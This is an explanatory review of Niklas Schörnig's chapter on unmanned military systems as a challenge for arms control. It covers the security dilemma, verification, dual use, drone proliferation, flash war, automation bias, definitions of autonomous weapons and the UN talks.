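# Niklas Schörnig's "Unmanned Systems: The Robotic Revolution as a Challenge for Arms Control"

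## The chapter and the arms control theory behind it

An unmanned system, or "uncrewed" system in newer texts, is a military vehicle or machine with no person on board. Drones are the most familiar kind. Some unmanned systems have a pilot at a distant control station, and some carry out parts of a mission by themselves. Arms control covers the limits that states agree to place on weapons, on their use or on the secrecy around them, in the hope of making war less likely or less destructive. Schörnig (2019) concludes in *Unmanned Systems* that these machines are developing faster than the limits on them.

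Niklas Schörnig studies modern warfare and arms control at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). He has been a senior research fellow there since 2005, according to EUNPDC eLearning, an online non-proliferation course that PRIF produces with European Union money. He wrote his doctorate on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s and now co-heads PRIF's research group on emerging disruptive technologies. He and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich also wrote a course unit on that subject, *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, whose latest version dates from May 2026.

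The chapter appears in *Information Technology for Peace and Security* (Reuter, 2019), a 19-chapter textbook for students, teachers and practitioners from computer science, IT security, political science and peace research. Because its readers have such different backgrounds, Schörnig explains to computer scientists why states sign treaties and to political scientists why a satellite link delays a drone. The chapter begins with learning objectives and ends with exercises. It synthesizes other people's research and presents no original data, and a couple of its technical claims rest on private conversations with air force personnel.

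A second edition followed in 2024. The table of contents in *2nd Edition of Information Technology for Peace and Security Published* (2024), an announcement by PEASEC, Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, lists Schörnig's chapter under its old title as chapter 17, starting on page 351, in the part on artificial intelligence. In the first edition, it was in the part on cyber arms control, directly before a chapter on verification in cyberspace. The move doesn't necessarily mean that the argument changed. In *Outlook*, the new edition's closing chapter, Reuter, Aal and colleagues (2024), including Schörnig, expect people to shift from directly controlling military machines to overseeing them. They leave open whether states will agree on a treaty, a norm or a weaker code of conduct for lethal autonomous weapons, roughly those that select and attack human targets without human intervention.

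### The thesis and where it came from

Schörnig makes two claims in the 2019 chapter. The first is that robots and the software that runs them will most likely destabilise relations between states, even though they look attractive to any single military at first glance because they keep soldiers out of danger, react faster than people and don't fall asleep on guard duty. The second is that the traditional tools of arms control, such as inspections and exchanges of information, have fallen behind and cannot contain the damage. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a heavy missile in a fixed silo can tempt both sides to shoot first and still be very easy to count. The combination would make unmanned systems a special problem.

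Schörnig's argument rests on five problems. First, computers shorten the time for decisions. Second, people under pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Third, a weapon's worth depends more on the quality of its software and less on numbers. Fourth, inspectors cannot verify software without very intrusive measures. Fifth, machine learning produces systems whose abilities even their developers struggle to understand. Schörnig does not claim the list is complete, and he gives each problem only about a paragraph.

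Schörnig made the first half of the thesis well before the chapter, in *Robot Warriors* (2010), PRIF Report No. 100. More than 45 states had drones or were developing them at the time, and he warned that their spread was destabilising and could lower the threshold for using force. He was worried that drones were being armed and were becoming less dependent on a pilot. He argued that Western states had a particular reason to buy them, because drones spare a country's own troops and the public was increasingly uneasy about casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. He wanted the West to accept limits while it still held the technological lead, because later it would no longer be able to set the terms, but he doubted that it would. Germany had been one of the strongest advocates of arms control, yet PRIF noted when it presented the report that the German government was itself interested in armed drones.

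That window has closed. When the chapter appeared in 2019, most experts estimated that more than 90 countries had military drones. Schörnig and Sauer now assume more than 100, and they describe how China and Turkey became major suppliers while American export rules held back sales of US models. The chapter focuses on a different obstacle, which is that inspectors can count aircraft without learning what their software does. This problem would remain even if every government wanted limits.

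### Why states arm

States sometimes buy weapons for reasons that have little to do with security. A programme may keep jobs in a powerful politician's constituency, and an advanced weapon can signal modernity and status, as nuclear weapons do. Schörnig mentions these motives but sets them aside because he considers security the most common one. This simplification matters because arms control theory is designed for states that arm out of fear. A government that wants drones for prestige or jobs gains little from a treaty that reassures it about its neighbour.

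Realist scholars of international relations, such as Kenneth Waltz, call relations between states anarchic. They mean that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their treaties, not that states are constantly at war. Each state must therefore look after its own survival. This leads to the security dilemma, for which Schörnig cites a 1950 article by John Herz. Suppose a state buys armed drones purely to guard its border. Its neighbour can't be sure of this intention, and the drones could cross the border, so it buys air defences and drones of its own. The first state sees this as a threat, and both have now spent money to become less safe. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive. If the cycle continues, it becomes an arms race, with growing fear on all sides and a high likelihood of miscalculation and war.

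Other theorists think a balance of power can stop the spiral, because rivals of about equal strength cannot expect to win by attacking. But governments rarely know exactly what the other side has, and faulty intelligence on both sides starts the race again. Strength is even harder to measure when states compete on the quality of their weapons. States copy the weapons that won recent wars and buy the newest technology to make sure no rival fields it first, a pressure Barry Buzan discussed in 1987 as the "technological imperative". Reuter and colleagues likewise hold that fast technical advance aggravates the security dilemma.

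### What arms control is for

Disarmament means giving up all weapons, or all weapons of one type, or the process of getting there. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles was disarmament in this sense: it abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and, as Schörnig and Sauer record, the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. (The treaty ended in 2019.)

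Arms control covers more than bans. An agreement can freeze a stock of weapons or allow it to grow by a fixed amount within a set period. It can also regulate how states use a weapon without limiting how many they have. Some agreements, known as confidence- and security-building measures, set no limits and only require governments to invite observers to manoeuvres, permit overflights and short-notice inspections, or exchange information. A government that rejects a ban on some kind of military robot may therefore still accept other forms of arms control for it. The chapter's claim that the traditional tools have fallen behind has to hold for this whole range of agreements.

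Schörnig takes the aims of arms control from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. The aims are to avoid war, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it breaks out. Schörnig ranks avoiding war above the other two, which matters when the aims conflict. Sending a robot in place of a soldier makes war less bloody, at least for the side that uses it. But if robots also make governments more willing to use force, as he warned in 2010, then by his ranking the greater risk of war outweighs the reduction in bloodshed.

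The chapter follows the same ranking. Schörnig discusses the legal and ethical objections to autonomous weapons at some length, but he rests his own case on international security. He observes that the security argument gained ground after major powers in the UN talks on these weapons were unimpressed by the legal and ethical ones.

### Strategic stability, and why equal numbers do not secure it

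Schörnig uses the idea of strategic stability to judge whether a weapon makes war more likely. A situation is stable when no side has an incentive to launch a surprise attack, because no side has a significant chance of winning that way. During the Cold War, the usual shorthand for this was parity, meaning equal numbers in certain categories of weapon. His example is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

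This kind of parity relies on counting. The parties agree on categories and on how many items each side may hold, then check the totals. An individual tank's capabilities matter little as long as the two sides' tanks are roughly equal in value.

Equal numbers can still leave both sides tempted to attack. In a hypothetical case, two states have 100 combat aircraft each. If a surprise attacker would lose 20 aircraft and destroy only 10, it would be left with 80 against 90 and have no reason to strike. But if better weapons let it destroy 70 for the same loss, it would be left with 80 against 30. Each side then has a reason to strike first and a reason to suspect that the other is about to. Schelling and Halperin therefore considered the idea of stability incomplete unless it also meant being "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic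 Stability*, the article Schörnig relies on most for this part of his argument, Altmann and Sauer (2017) add that parity today offers little reassurance when a new technology with a clear military advantage seems close at hand.

From all this Schörnig draws up what a stable situation needs:

- **Parity.** Where relations are poor, the two sides should be about equal in numbers and in capabilities.
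- **Transparency.** Each side should know what the other has and how it plans to fight.
- **A defensive force structure.** Neither side should be able to disarm the other in a first strike, or expect a one-sided technical breakthrough.
- **Deceleration.** A crisis should move slowly enough for governments to talk to each other and to double-check signs of an attack.
- **Verification.** Each side should be able to establish whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

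The five problems correspond fairly well to these conditions. Speed and automation bias work against deceleration, software quality against parity, and hidden code and machine learning against transparency and verification. Schörnig gives the least support for the idea that unmanned systems undermine a defensive force structure. He reports that a pilot blacks out in turns above 6 to 8 g (six to eight times the force of gravity), whereas experts expect pilotless jets to manage 20 g or more, enough to outfly anti-aircraft missiles and make classical defences useless. He cites a conversation with German air force officers and does not consider whether anyone could use such aircraft to disarm an opponent.

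The conditions can also conflict, which the chapter does not discuss. If one air force hands more of its decisions to computers, its rival can restore parity by doing the same, but any crisis between the two then moves faster. A treaty that aimed only at equal capabilities could therefore make crises more dangerous.

The jet example better supports a different point, that counting weapons is a weak basis for arms control. Schörnig expects that air forces could easily upgrade existing jets with a module for unmanned operation. An inspector would then find the same number of aircraft as the year before, but that number would no longer be a good guide to the military balance. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, similarly locates the military value of unmanned systems in control software and in the way many components work together.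 Unmanned systems are also hard to fit into treaty categories. Russia held that the 1987 missile treaty should cover long-range drones, and the United States held that it did not.

Schörnig and Sauer have since gone further and called counting weapons based on new technologies "a futile exercise". That seems right for small drones that a workshop can assemble from civilian parts, but too strong for everything else. The American Sea Hunter, a robotic ship 40 metres long, can be counted like any other ship. Counting machines of that size still puts a ceiling on their number, though not on their capabilities.

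### The verification dilemma

Schörnig calls agreeing on limits "only half the battle". The reason is again anarchy, since no higher authority will make states keep their promises and they have to check on one another. He does not think verification is strictly necessary, because states sometimes sign agreements without it, but he thinks it raises trust in an agreement tremendously.

State-sponsored hacking, which Reuter and colleagues describe as a prisoner's dilemma, shows the logic most clearly. Every country would be better off if all of them stopped, but cheating is easy, so none can safely stop alone. Verification makes restraint much less risky if it lets a state be confident of catching a cheat in time to respond. This helps most where governments arm out of fear. A government that would still prefer to be the only one armed will look for ways around the inspectors.

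More certainty about compliance, however, requires more intrusion, and states resist intrusion because whatever an inspector learns could help an opponent in a war. This problem is called the verification dilemma. Inspectors' practical powers are clearest in the nuclear field. In the chapter after Schörnig's in Reuter's textbook, Thomas Reinhold and Reuter list the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency: its staff enter nuclear and research facilities, seal equipment, install cameras, count devices, take samples and measure radiation. Each step adds certainty but also shows outsiders a little more of what the host would rather keep secret.

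This trade-off is tolerable for tanks. An inspector who counts them in a depot learns whether the state is within its limit but very little about how they perform in battle. The trade-off is far worse for software, because the code that would show whether a machine can attack on its own also shows how it fights.

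## Dual use, military competition and the risk of rapid escalation

Schörnig notes that military research drove innovation in weapons for a very long time, and civilian uses were often a by-product. He dates the reversal to the end of the Cold War. Civilian IT has since outpaced military IT, and almost all military products now contain commercial off-the-shelf components. Schörnig argues that civilian technology makes military robots affordable and that rivalry leads states to buy them. Jamming and signal delay then give armed forces a reason to leave more decisions to the machines, and the resulting speed makes a crisis harder to stop.

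### Military money and civilian parts

Armed forces still steer some technology. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle came close to finishing the 240-kilometre course. A year later five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course, and the winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford team. Schörnig traces the current work on self-driving cars back to this contest. Technology has since also moved from civilian to military use. Self-driving cars map their surroundings with lidar, a type of laser sensor that military robots also need. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that its price had dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

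In October 2000, almost a year before the attacks of 11 September, the US Congress set a goal that a third of American deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In 2012 the strike fleet was still far from its target, although drones made up about a third of all US military aircraft, counting small hand-launched models.

Schörnig calls dual use, the potential of a component, product or program to serve both civilian and military purposes, "a severe issue for arms control", but he does not elaborate. The only drawback of commercial parts he describes is a security problem for their owner. In 2011 a common keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, turned up in drone control stations at Creech Air Force Base that had no connection to outside networks. One possible explanation he heard from US Air Force personnel is that commercial hardware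 was already infected when it arrived.

Dual use matters for arms control partly because there is no rare material to watch. A nuclear programme needs fissile material and a complicated way of enriching it, both of which inspectors and export officials can look for. Schörnig and Sauer point out that someone building an autonomous weapon needs nothing comparable, and the software can be stolen online. The war in Ukraine is a partial exception. *UAVs* (2026), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine could sustain its mass production of drones without affordable off-the-shelf electronics, motors and batteries. Western sanctions have made such parts harder for Russia to get, and Chinese limits on direct exports have done the same to Ukraine. These choke points have raised costs and caused delays without stopping either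 side, because both have turned to intermediaries and domestic production.

Many civilians also have legitimate uses for drones. CNTR Monitor's *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024) puts worldwide civilian sales of small drones at 8.8 billion dollars in 2022 and projects almost 55 billion in 2030. Schörnig and Sauer raise the problem of balancing civilian interests against military restrictions when they discuss nanotechnology, but it applies at least as strongly to drones, because a rule strict enough to keep quadcopters away from armies would also keep them away from farmers and surveyors.

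Civilian drones are also easy to convert into weapons. Many of the one-way attack drones in Ukraine are repurposed commercial quadcopters. Others are modified racing drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a tank. The same model can scout one day and carry explosives the next. According to CNTR Monitor, practically any university aviation department could assemble small drones from freely available parts. Non-state actors benefit too. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, count two extremist plots involving drones that US law enforcement stopped within two years, and seven arrests in Australia over a plan to use a drone loaded with explosives.

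Dual use is a stronger objection to controls on supply than to rules on use. Altmann and Sauer cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which protects soldiers' eyes without restricting other uses of lasers. Dual use therefore forces arms control to regulate how armies use a technology, which is harder to observe than what they buy.

### How far drones have spread

Schörnig's figures for the spread of drones are now out of date, and the change is much larger for armed drones than for drones in general. The best current count is in Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (2026), but it covers only armed MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones, which are aircraft-sized machines like the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

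| Type of drone | Date | States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any military drone | 2012 | 76 | Schörnig |
| Any military drone | 2019 | more than 90 | Schörnig |
| Any military drone | 2025 | more than 100 | Schörnig and Sauer |
| Armed drones, including states still seeking them | 2017 | about 30 | Schörnig |
| Armed MALE drones | start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
| Armed MALE drones | end of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
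| Armed MALE drones | November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

Counts of countries with armed drones depend heavily on definitions. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that more than 40 countries had them in 2024 and that 118 have them today. Purchases alone are unlikely to explain that increase, so the higher figure probably includes much smaller machines. The count of 54 excludes one-way attack drones, which now matter more in some wars. Ukraine's Bayraktars have hardly been seen since August 2022, but the country set out to build a million small piloted attack drones in 2024.

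The habit of copying what has just worked explains the record of drone sales better than the fear that a rival will field a new weapon first. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and 2023. Loitering munitions, single-use drones that circle until they find a target, date from the late 1980s but attracted significant interest abroad only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Turkey likewise rose as an exporter partly because its drones received good press in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and it made 65 percent of the armed-drone sales by China, Turkey and the United States since 2018. Drone Wars UK's country list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), suggests that Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige rather than out of concern about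 a rival.

Growth in the number of operators of medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones has slowed since 2023. Drone Wars UK suggests several possible reasons, including limited production at the Turkish manufacturer Baykar and a lack of new buyers because most states able to pay have already bought. States may also be waiting to see whether one-way attack drones are the better purchase. In that case the slowdown would be weak evidence about the spread of drones as a whole. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that production and exports are much higher than before and that no binding instrument is devoted to armed drones.

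### Why remote control pushes towards autonomy

A remotely controlled drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Many drones return to base when they lose the signal, so a fairly simple jammer can end an important mission. A drone that finds and attacks its target on its own doesn't depend on such a link. CNTR Monitor describes the resulting cycle, in which jamming increases the pressure to automate drones, and automated drones increase the pressure to automate the defences against them.

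Distance adds delay. Commands to a drone on the other side of the world usually pass through a geostationary satellite, 35,786 kilometres above the equator. Before an operator's response can reach the drone, the picture has to travel up to the satellite and down to the control station, and the command has to travel up and down again. At the speed of light, these four legs take

4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds.

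This matches the half-second that Schörnig gives as the minimum. The calculation assumes that the satellite is directly overhead. If it is on the horizon for both the drone and the station, the figure is about 0.56 seconds. Decoding and other processing raise the total to several seconds, though the exact values for particular systems are classified. A jet at 300 metres per second flies about 140 metres in the light-travel time alone and 900 metres in three seconds, so the delay is acceptable for watching a building but far too long for a dogfight.

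Jamming and signal delay can also be addressed without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine use flying relays to keep a strong signal at low altitude, and Russia has invested in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Low-orbit satellite networks have also weakened the argument that controlling drones from far away involves too much delay. With satellites at a height of about 550 kilometres, a signal takes roughly seven thousandths of a second to cover the four legs from operator to satellite to drone and back. IISS reports that the terminals now fit on much smaller drones than before.

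Engineers can't remove the time a person needs to look, think and decide. Schörnig and Sauer therefore treat this human delay as part of the problem, and they see speed as the main motive for autonomy, ahead of protection from jamming. If they are right, better communications will slow the trend toward autonomy without ending it. Armies will be tempted to do without a pilot when seconds matter, and will keep one otherwise.

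### Flash war

When both sides have machines that react faster than people, each side's reactions can trigger the other's. Altmann and Sauer describe how this might happen if two swarms of armed drones were close together during a severe political crisis. A sensor on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The swarm's software has a split second to respond and may order a counter-attack, because waiting could mean losing the swarm. The other side's software detects a real attack and responds to it. The shooting is well under way before a commander on either side understands the situation. Neither military could have tested for this interaction, because neither has access to the other's software.

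Like other experts, Schörnig asks whether such a "flash war" is possible. The term comes from "flash crashes" on financial markets, and he lists those of American share prices in 2010, the British pound in 2016 and the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2017. He writes that trading programs reacting to one another probably started them. Altmann and Sauer are a little more careful about the 2010 crash and give high-speed trading an "essential role". The difference matters little here, because a program that only amplifies a shock would be dangerous enough in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer also give a clearer example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to 23.7 million dollars before one of the sellers stepped in.

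The analogy with financial markets shows convincingly that programs can each work as designed and together produce a result that nobody wanted. However, it supports the idea of a flash skirmish better than that of a flash war. A trading program can place another order instantly and at almost no cost, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and runs out of ammunition. After a fight between two swarms, governments would also still have to decide whether to commit the rest of their forces, although they would be deciding after losses and with poor information.

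The analogy is too reassuring in another respect. In 2010 automatic "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading and prevented further damage. They worked because one authority had power over all the traders, which no authority has over two armies. States can agree on a substitute, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a telephone call is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds.

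The war in Ukraine has not properly tested the idea of rapid escalation, despite the enormous number of drones there. Ukrainian officials told IISS that autonomous swarms are unlikely soon because of hardware and software problems. There are claims that one Ukrainian system identifies and attacks targets on its own, but few details are confirmed. The war also began long before such machines could have started it. The wargames that Altmann and Sauer cite support a separate claim, that leaders use force more readily when no pilot is at risk. They also state that their escalation argument applies only where both sides have autonomous weapons.

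Unmanned systems could also make a deliberate surprise attack more attractive. The chapter supports this claim only with its example of a pilotless jet. Altmann and Sauer argue more convincingly that small drones are cheap, risk no soldiers and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. Two operations in 2025 came close to what they had in mind. Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones secretly launched from inside Russia, and weeks later Israel opened its Twelve-Day War with Iran by using small drones against air defences, clearing the way for its aircraft. Any government that parks valuable aircraft in the open now has reason to fear such an attack in a crisis.

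### Automation bias

Automation bias makes keeping a person in charge a less reliable remedy for machine speed. Schörnig reports that people under time pressure usually do not question a computer's result, even when they have reasons to. Interface designers are trying to give operators at least some time to evaluate a computer's suggestion. He doubts this will solve the problem, because decisions are getting faster and an operator who stops the computer when it was right may face serious consequences.

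His source is a 1998 study of decision-making in highly automated aircraft cockpits. Pilots resemble weapon operators in their training and the pressure they work under, but only weapon operators face an enemy who would try to falsify their instrument readings. Misplaced trust in automation is therefore more dangerous in war than in civil aviation.

The Cold War, however, provides some evidence that people can resist a computer's alarm if they have a few minutes and a second source of information. American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack, with causes including sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Weapons that react in seconds remove that time, and automation can also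 remove the second source. At the Dubai Airshow in 2019, the US Air Force's chief of staff, David Goldfein, presented a simulated attack on a ship in which a satellite found the target and computers passed the data from machine to machine. The only human decision left was whether a destroyer should fire. A person in that position can refuse, but has little independent evidence for doing so.

### Safeguards and the race to the bottom

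Some roboticists expect autonomous weapons to behave better than soldiers because machines lack the fear, anger, grief and sexual drive that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, but a robot has no life to protect and could wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. In 2009, Ronald Arkin proposed building this restraint into the weapon as an "ethical governor", which would limit its ability to act unethically.

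Critics reply that nobody can write such a governor. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and both judgements depend on context. Schörnig and Sauer still consider such judgements beyond current technology, and they add that image-recognition systems are easy to fool. Proponents answer that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who also fail at these tasks. That is a reasonable standard, but a machine would have to meet it while the enemy is trying to mislead it.

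Schörnig's own objection would hold even if the governor worked. Suppose two states have similar weapons, the governor makes each weapon slightly slower, and the faster side usually wins. Switching the governor off gives a state an advantage over a rival that leaves its own on, and avoids a disadvantage against a rival that has switched its own off. Each state therefore does better without the governor whatever the other does, so both end up with unrestrained weapons and neither gains a lead. Schörnig considers this "race to the bottom" far more realistic than mutual restraint wherever militaries suspect that a safeguard reduces performance.

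Checking a target against a list of forbidden sites takes a computer almost no time, while waiting to see whether someone is carrying a rifle may take several seconds, so the race threatens the second kind of safeguard much more. Some safeguards also protect the military that uses them. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives militaries a selfish reason to keep people involved. They have no such reason to keep restraints that only benefit enemy civilians.

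American officials have worried about this kind of competition for years. The US Air Force's chief scientist warned in 2010 that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding highly autonomous systems without the testing that the United States would demand. In 2016 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, said that his country would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events outpaced human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate. Armies have long been able to send a drone's target data straight to the artillery, but most countries have kept a human in between for political reasons. CNTR Monitor finds that this practice is becoming less and less common on the battlefields in Ukraine.

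## Defining robots and autonomous weapons

A rule against handing decisions to machines has to specify which machines and which decisions. Schörnig starts with a broad definition of a robot from Armin Krishnan's 2009 book *Killer Robots*: a machine that senses its surroundings, runs on a program and acts on those surroundings. Bomb-disposal robots, self-driving cars, drones, robotic arms in car factories and even programmable thermostats all qualify. The definition helps show that a robot need not look like a person, but it is too broad for a treaty because it doesn't specify whether the machine is armed or how much control anyone has over it.

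For drones, Schörnig quotes the US military's 2008 definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle as a powered aircraft that carries no human operator, gets its lift from aerodynamic forces, flies autonomously or by remote control, and may be expendable or recoverable. Cruise missiles also fit this description, and the definition excludes them only by listing them as an exception, along with ballistic missiles and artillery projectiles. One-way attack drones have made that exception hard to apply, since a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target does what a cruise missile does, usually more slowly and for less money.

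### Degrees of autonomy

Some governments and companies prefer to call their machines "automated" because the word suggests control and predictability, whereas "autonomous" can suggest free will. The Pentagon has never objected to "autonomous". Schörnig follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey in treating the difference as a matter of degree. An automated machine carries out a programmed sequence in a structured environment where few variables matter, like a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous machine has more sensors, processes far more data and can operate in unstructured environments. Sharkey says both still depend on "the humble IF/THEN statement". In practice, an operator finds an autonomous machine's behaviour much harder to predict in real time.

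Sharkey wrote this in 2010, before neural networks became the standard method for image recognition. Programmers don't write the rules such a network uses to distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the IF/THEN description now fits mainly the last step, where the software compares a score with a threshold and then fires or holds fire. These systems are even harder to predict, but that doesn't create a sharp line between the two terms.

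The usual way to describe human influence over robots comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who divided a decision into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Armed forces have since adapted this "OODA loop" to robots. A person is *in* the loop if they must start or carry out the important functions, such as releasing a weapon. A person is *on* the loop if the machine can perform a critical function by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. A person is *out of* the loop if they have virtually no chance to intervene until the action is over.

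Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on time as much as on design. An anti-ship missile covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds at 300 metres per second, but in just over three seconds at 900. A sailor who can stop the ship's defensive gun with a button may be on the loop against the slower missile but, in practice, out of it against the faster one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

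In 2019 Schörnig stressed that there was no commonly accepted definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). He used the definition in the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, quoting the 2017 version. It covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The weapon must perform both critical functions, selecting and engaging, itself. The definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override (human on the loop) as well as those without such a supervisor (human out of the loop).

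The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the core of this definition. The new text replaces "a human operator" with "an operator", but it defines an operator as a person. Both versions have a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Schörnig uses the term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) only for an AWS that deliberately targets people, not one that may kill bystanders while attacking something else. His examples fall into the following categories.

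| Case | Who selects the target | Who engages it | AWS? | LAWS in Schörnig's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Yes | No, it shoots at missiles |
| German F124 frigate suggesting targets | Person | Person | No | No |
| Homing missile that a person has locked on | Person | Person fires, missile steers itself | No | No |
| Drone whose operator controls only the altitude, while software picks targets and fires | Machine | Machine | Yes | Only if it is meant to attack people |

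The F124 can track more than 1,000 potential targets over 400 kilometres, identify threats and propose an order in which to attack them. It still falls outside the definition because a person presses the trigger to engage the selected target. The operator of the drone in the last row may be busy controlling its altitude for the whole flight but is not in the loop, because altitude does not affect whether the drone attacks.

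A machine can be sophisticated without being an autonomous weapon. In October 2016, three American F/A-18 jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which worked out a search pattern over an area without human guidance. The drones coordinated with one another, which Phalanx guns cannot do, but they were not autonomous weapons because they did not select or engage targets.

The frigate is the most awkward case for the definition. If the crew accepts every suggestion because it has no time to check, a person has selected the targets only formally. Automation bias can thus make the definition meaningless in practice without changing how a weapon is classified.

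### What hangs on a definition

The dispute over drones and the 1987 missile treaty shows how the wording of a definition can affect which weapons a treaty bans. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. It banned ground-launched cruise missiles of intermediate range that delivered weapons. An armed American drone taking off from a runway fits that description fairly well, and Russia argued that the ban applied. The United States replied that the treaty covered missiles that fly one way, not aircraft that return. If the Russian reading had prevailed, the United States would have had to give up its long-range armed drones or break the treaty.

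Schörnig and Sauer note that the American position did not match Washington's practice in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states that limits exports of missiles and drones under the same rules. Its founders included drones in 1987 because they expected drones to carry weapons of mass destruction. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Those that have the range but carry less need an export licence, and members have more discretion over them.

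In 2020 the US government decided to treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as part of the less restricted export category, even if their payload and range put them in the more restricted one. This made slow, heavy drones such as the Reaper easier to export without any change to the aircraft. One stated aim was to increase trade opportunities for American companies. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Trump administration planned to go further and treat sales of large drones like sales of crewed fighter aircraft.

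A definition of autonomous weapons could fail in two ways. Even a very clear definition might not hold, as happened with the limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres when a powerful member wanted to sell more drones. A definition could also be too broad, like the wording of the missile treaty, which covered machines that its negotiators probably did not have in mind.

### From types of weapon to functions

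Schörnig's position has shifted since 2019. He and Sauer now see no need to distinguish autonomy from automation and consider the two words interchangeable. They also consider "LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) a poor name for the problem, because non-lethal force, such as blinding lasers, can also be objectionable, and because "autonomy" implies that machines can reflect, which they cannot.

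Schörnig and Sauer look at the targeting cycle, in which someone or something has to find a possible target, fix its position and identity, track it, select it for attack and engage it. Machines have long carried out the first three steps. The important question for them is who or what performs the last two, against what, where and when. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts people in a town may both select and engage targets by themselves, but the drone needs much stricter rules. The Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and most campaign groups have adopted this functional view.

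It is a clear improvement on the chapter's approach. It needs no exception for the Phalanx, and it does not exempt old weapons from scrutiny because their software is simple. But Schörnig and Sauer want the answers to ensure "meaningful human control", which is also difficult to define. They concede that no single standard fits every weapon, so engineers must build control into the design and commanders must preserve it in use, case by case.

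When a commander sends out a drone to destroy any tank it finds, the commander chooses the type of target, the area and the time, and the drone selects the particular tank. Whether this is meaningful control depends largely on how far and how long the drone may search. A drone that flies at 90 kilometres per hour for five minutes can reach any point within 7.5 kilometres, an area of about 177 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the search time, so in an hour the drone can reach more than 25,000 square kilometres, and the commander will know very little about who is in most of it.

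The functional approach therefore still leaves a problem of definition, but an easier one. Negotiators can set numerical limits on duration and area and list permitted targets, whereas no number marks the point at which automation becomes autonomy. The quality of a human decision is the hardest part to define. A rule can require a person to approve each attack, but it is much harder to specify how much that person must know, and how long they must have to think, for the approval to be meaningful.

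### The UN talks and their characterisation

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms that cause unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In 2017, a group of governmental experts replaced the informal meetings. Many participants favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can foresee or control. The second would allow autonomous attacks on military objects within limits on time, place and type of target.

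In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether it would be binding. After the September 2025 session, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition and human control as the main disagreements and thought the group might well fail. The group agreed on the elements on 4 September 2026.

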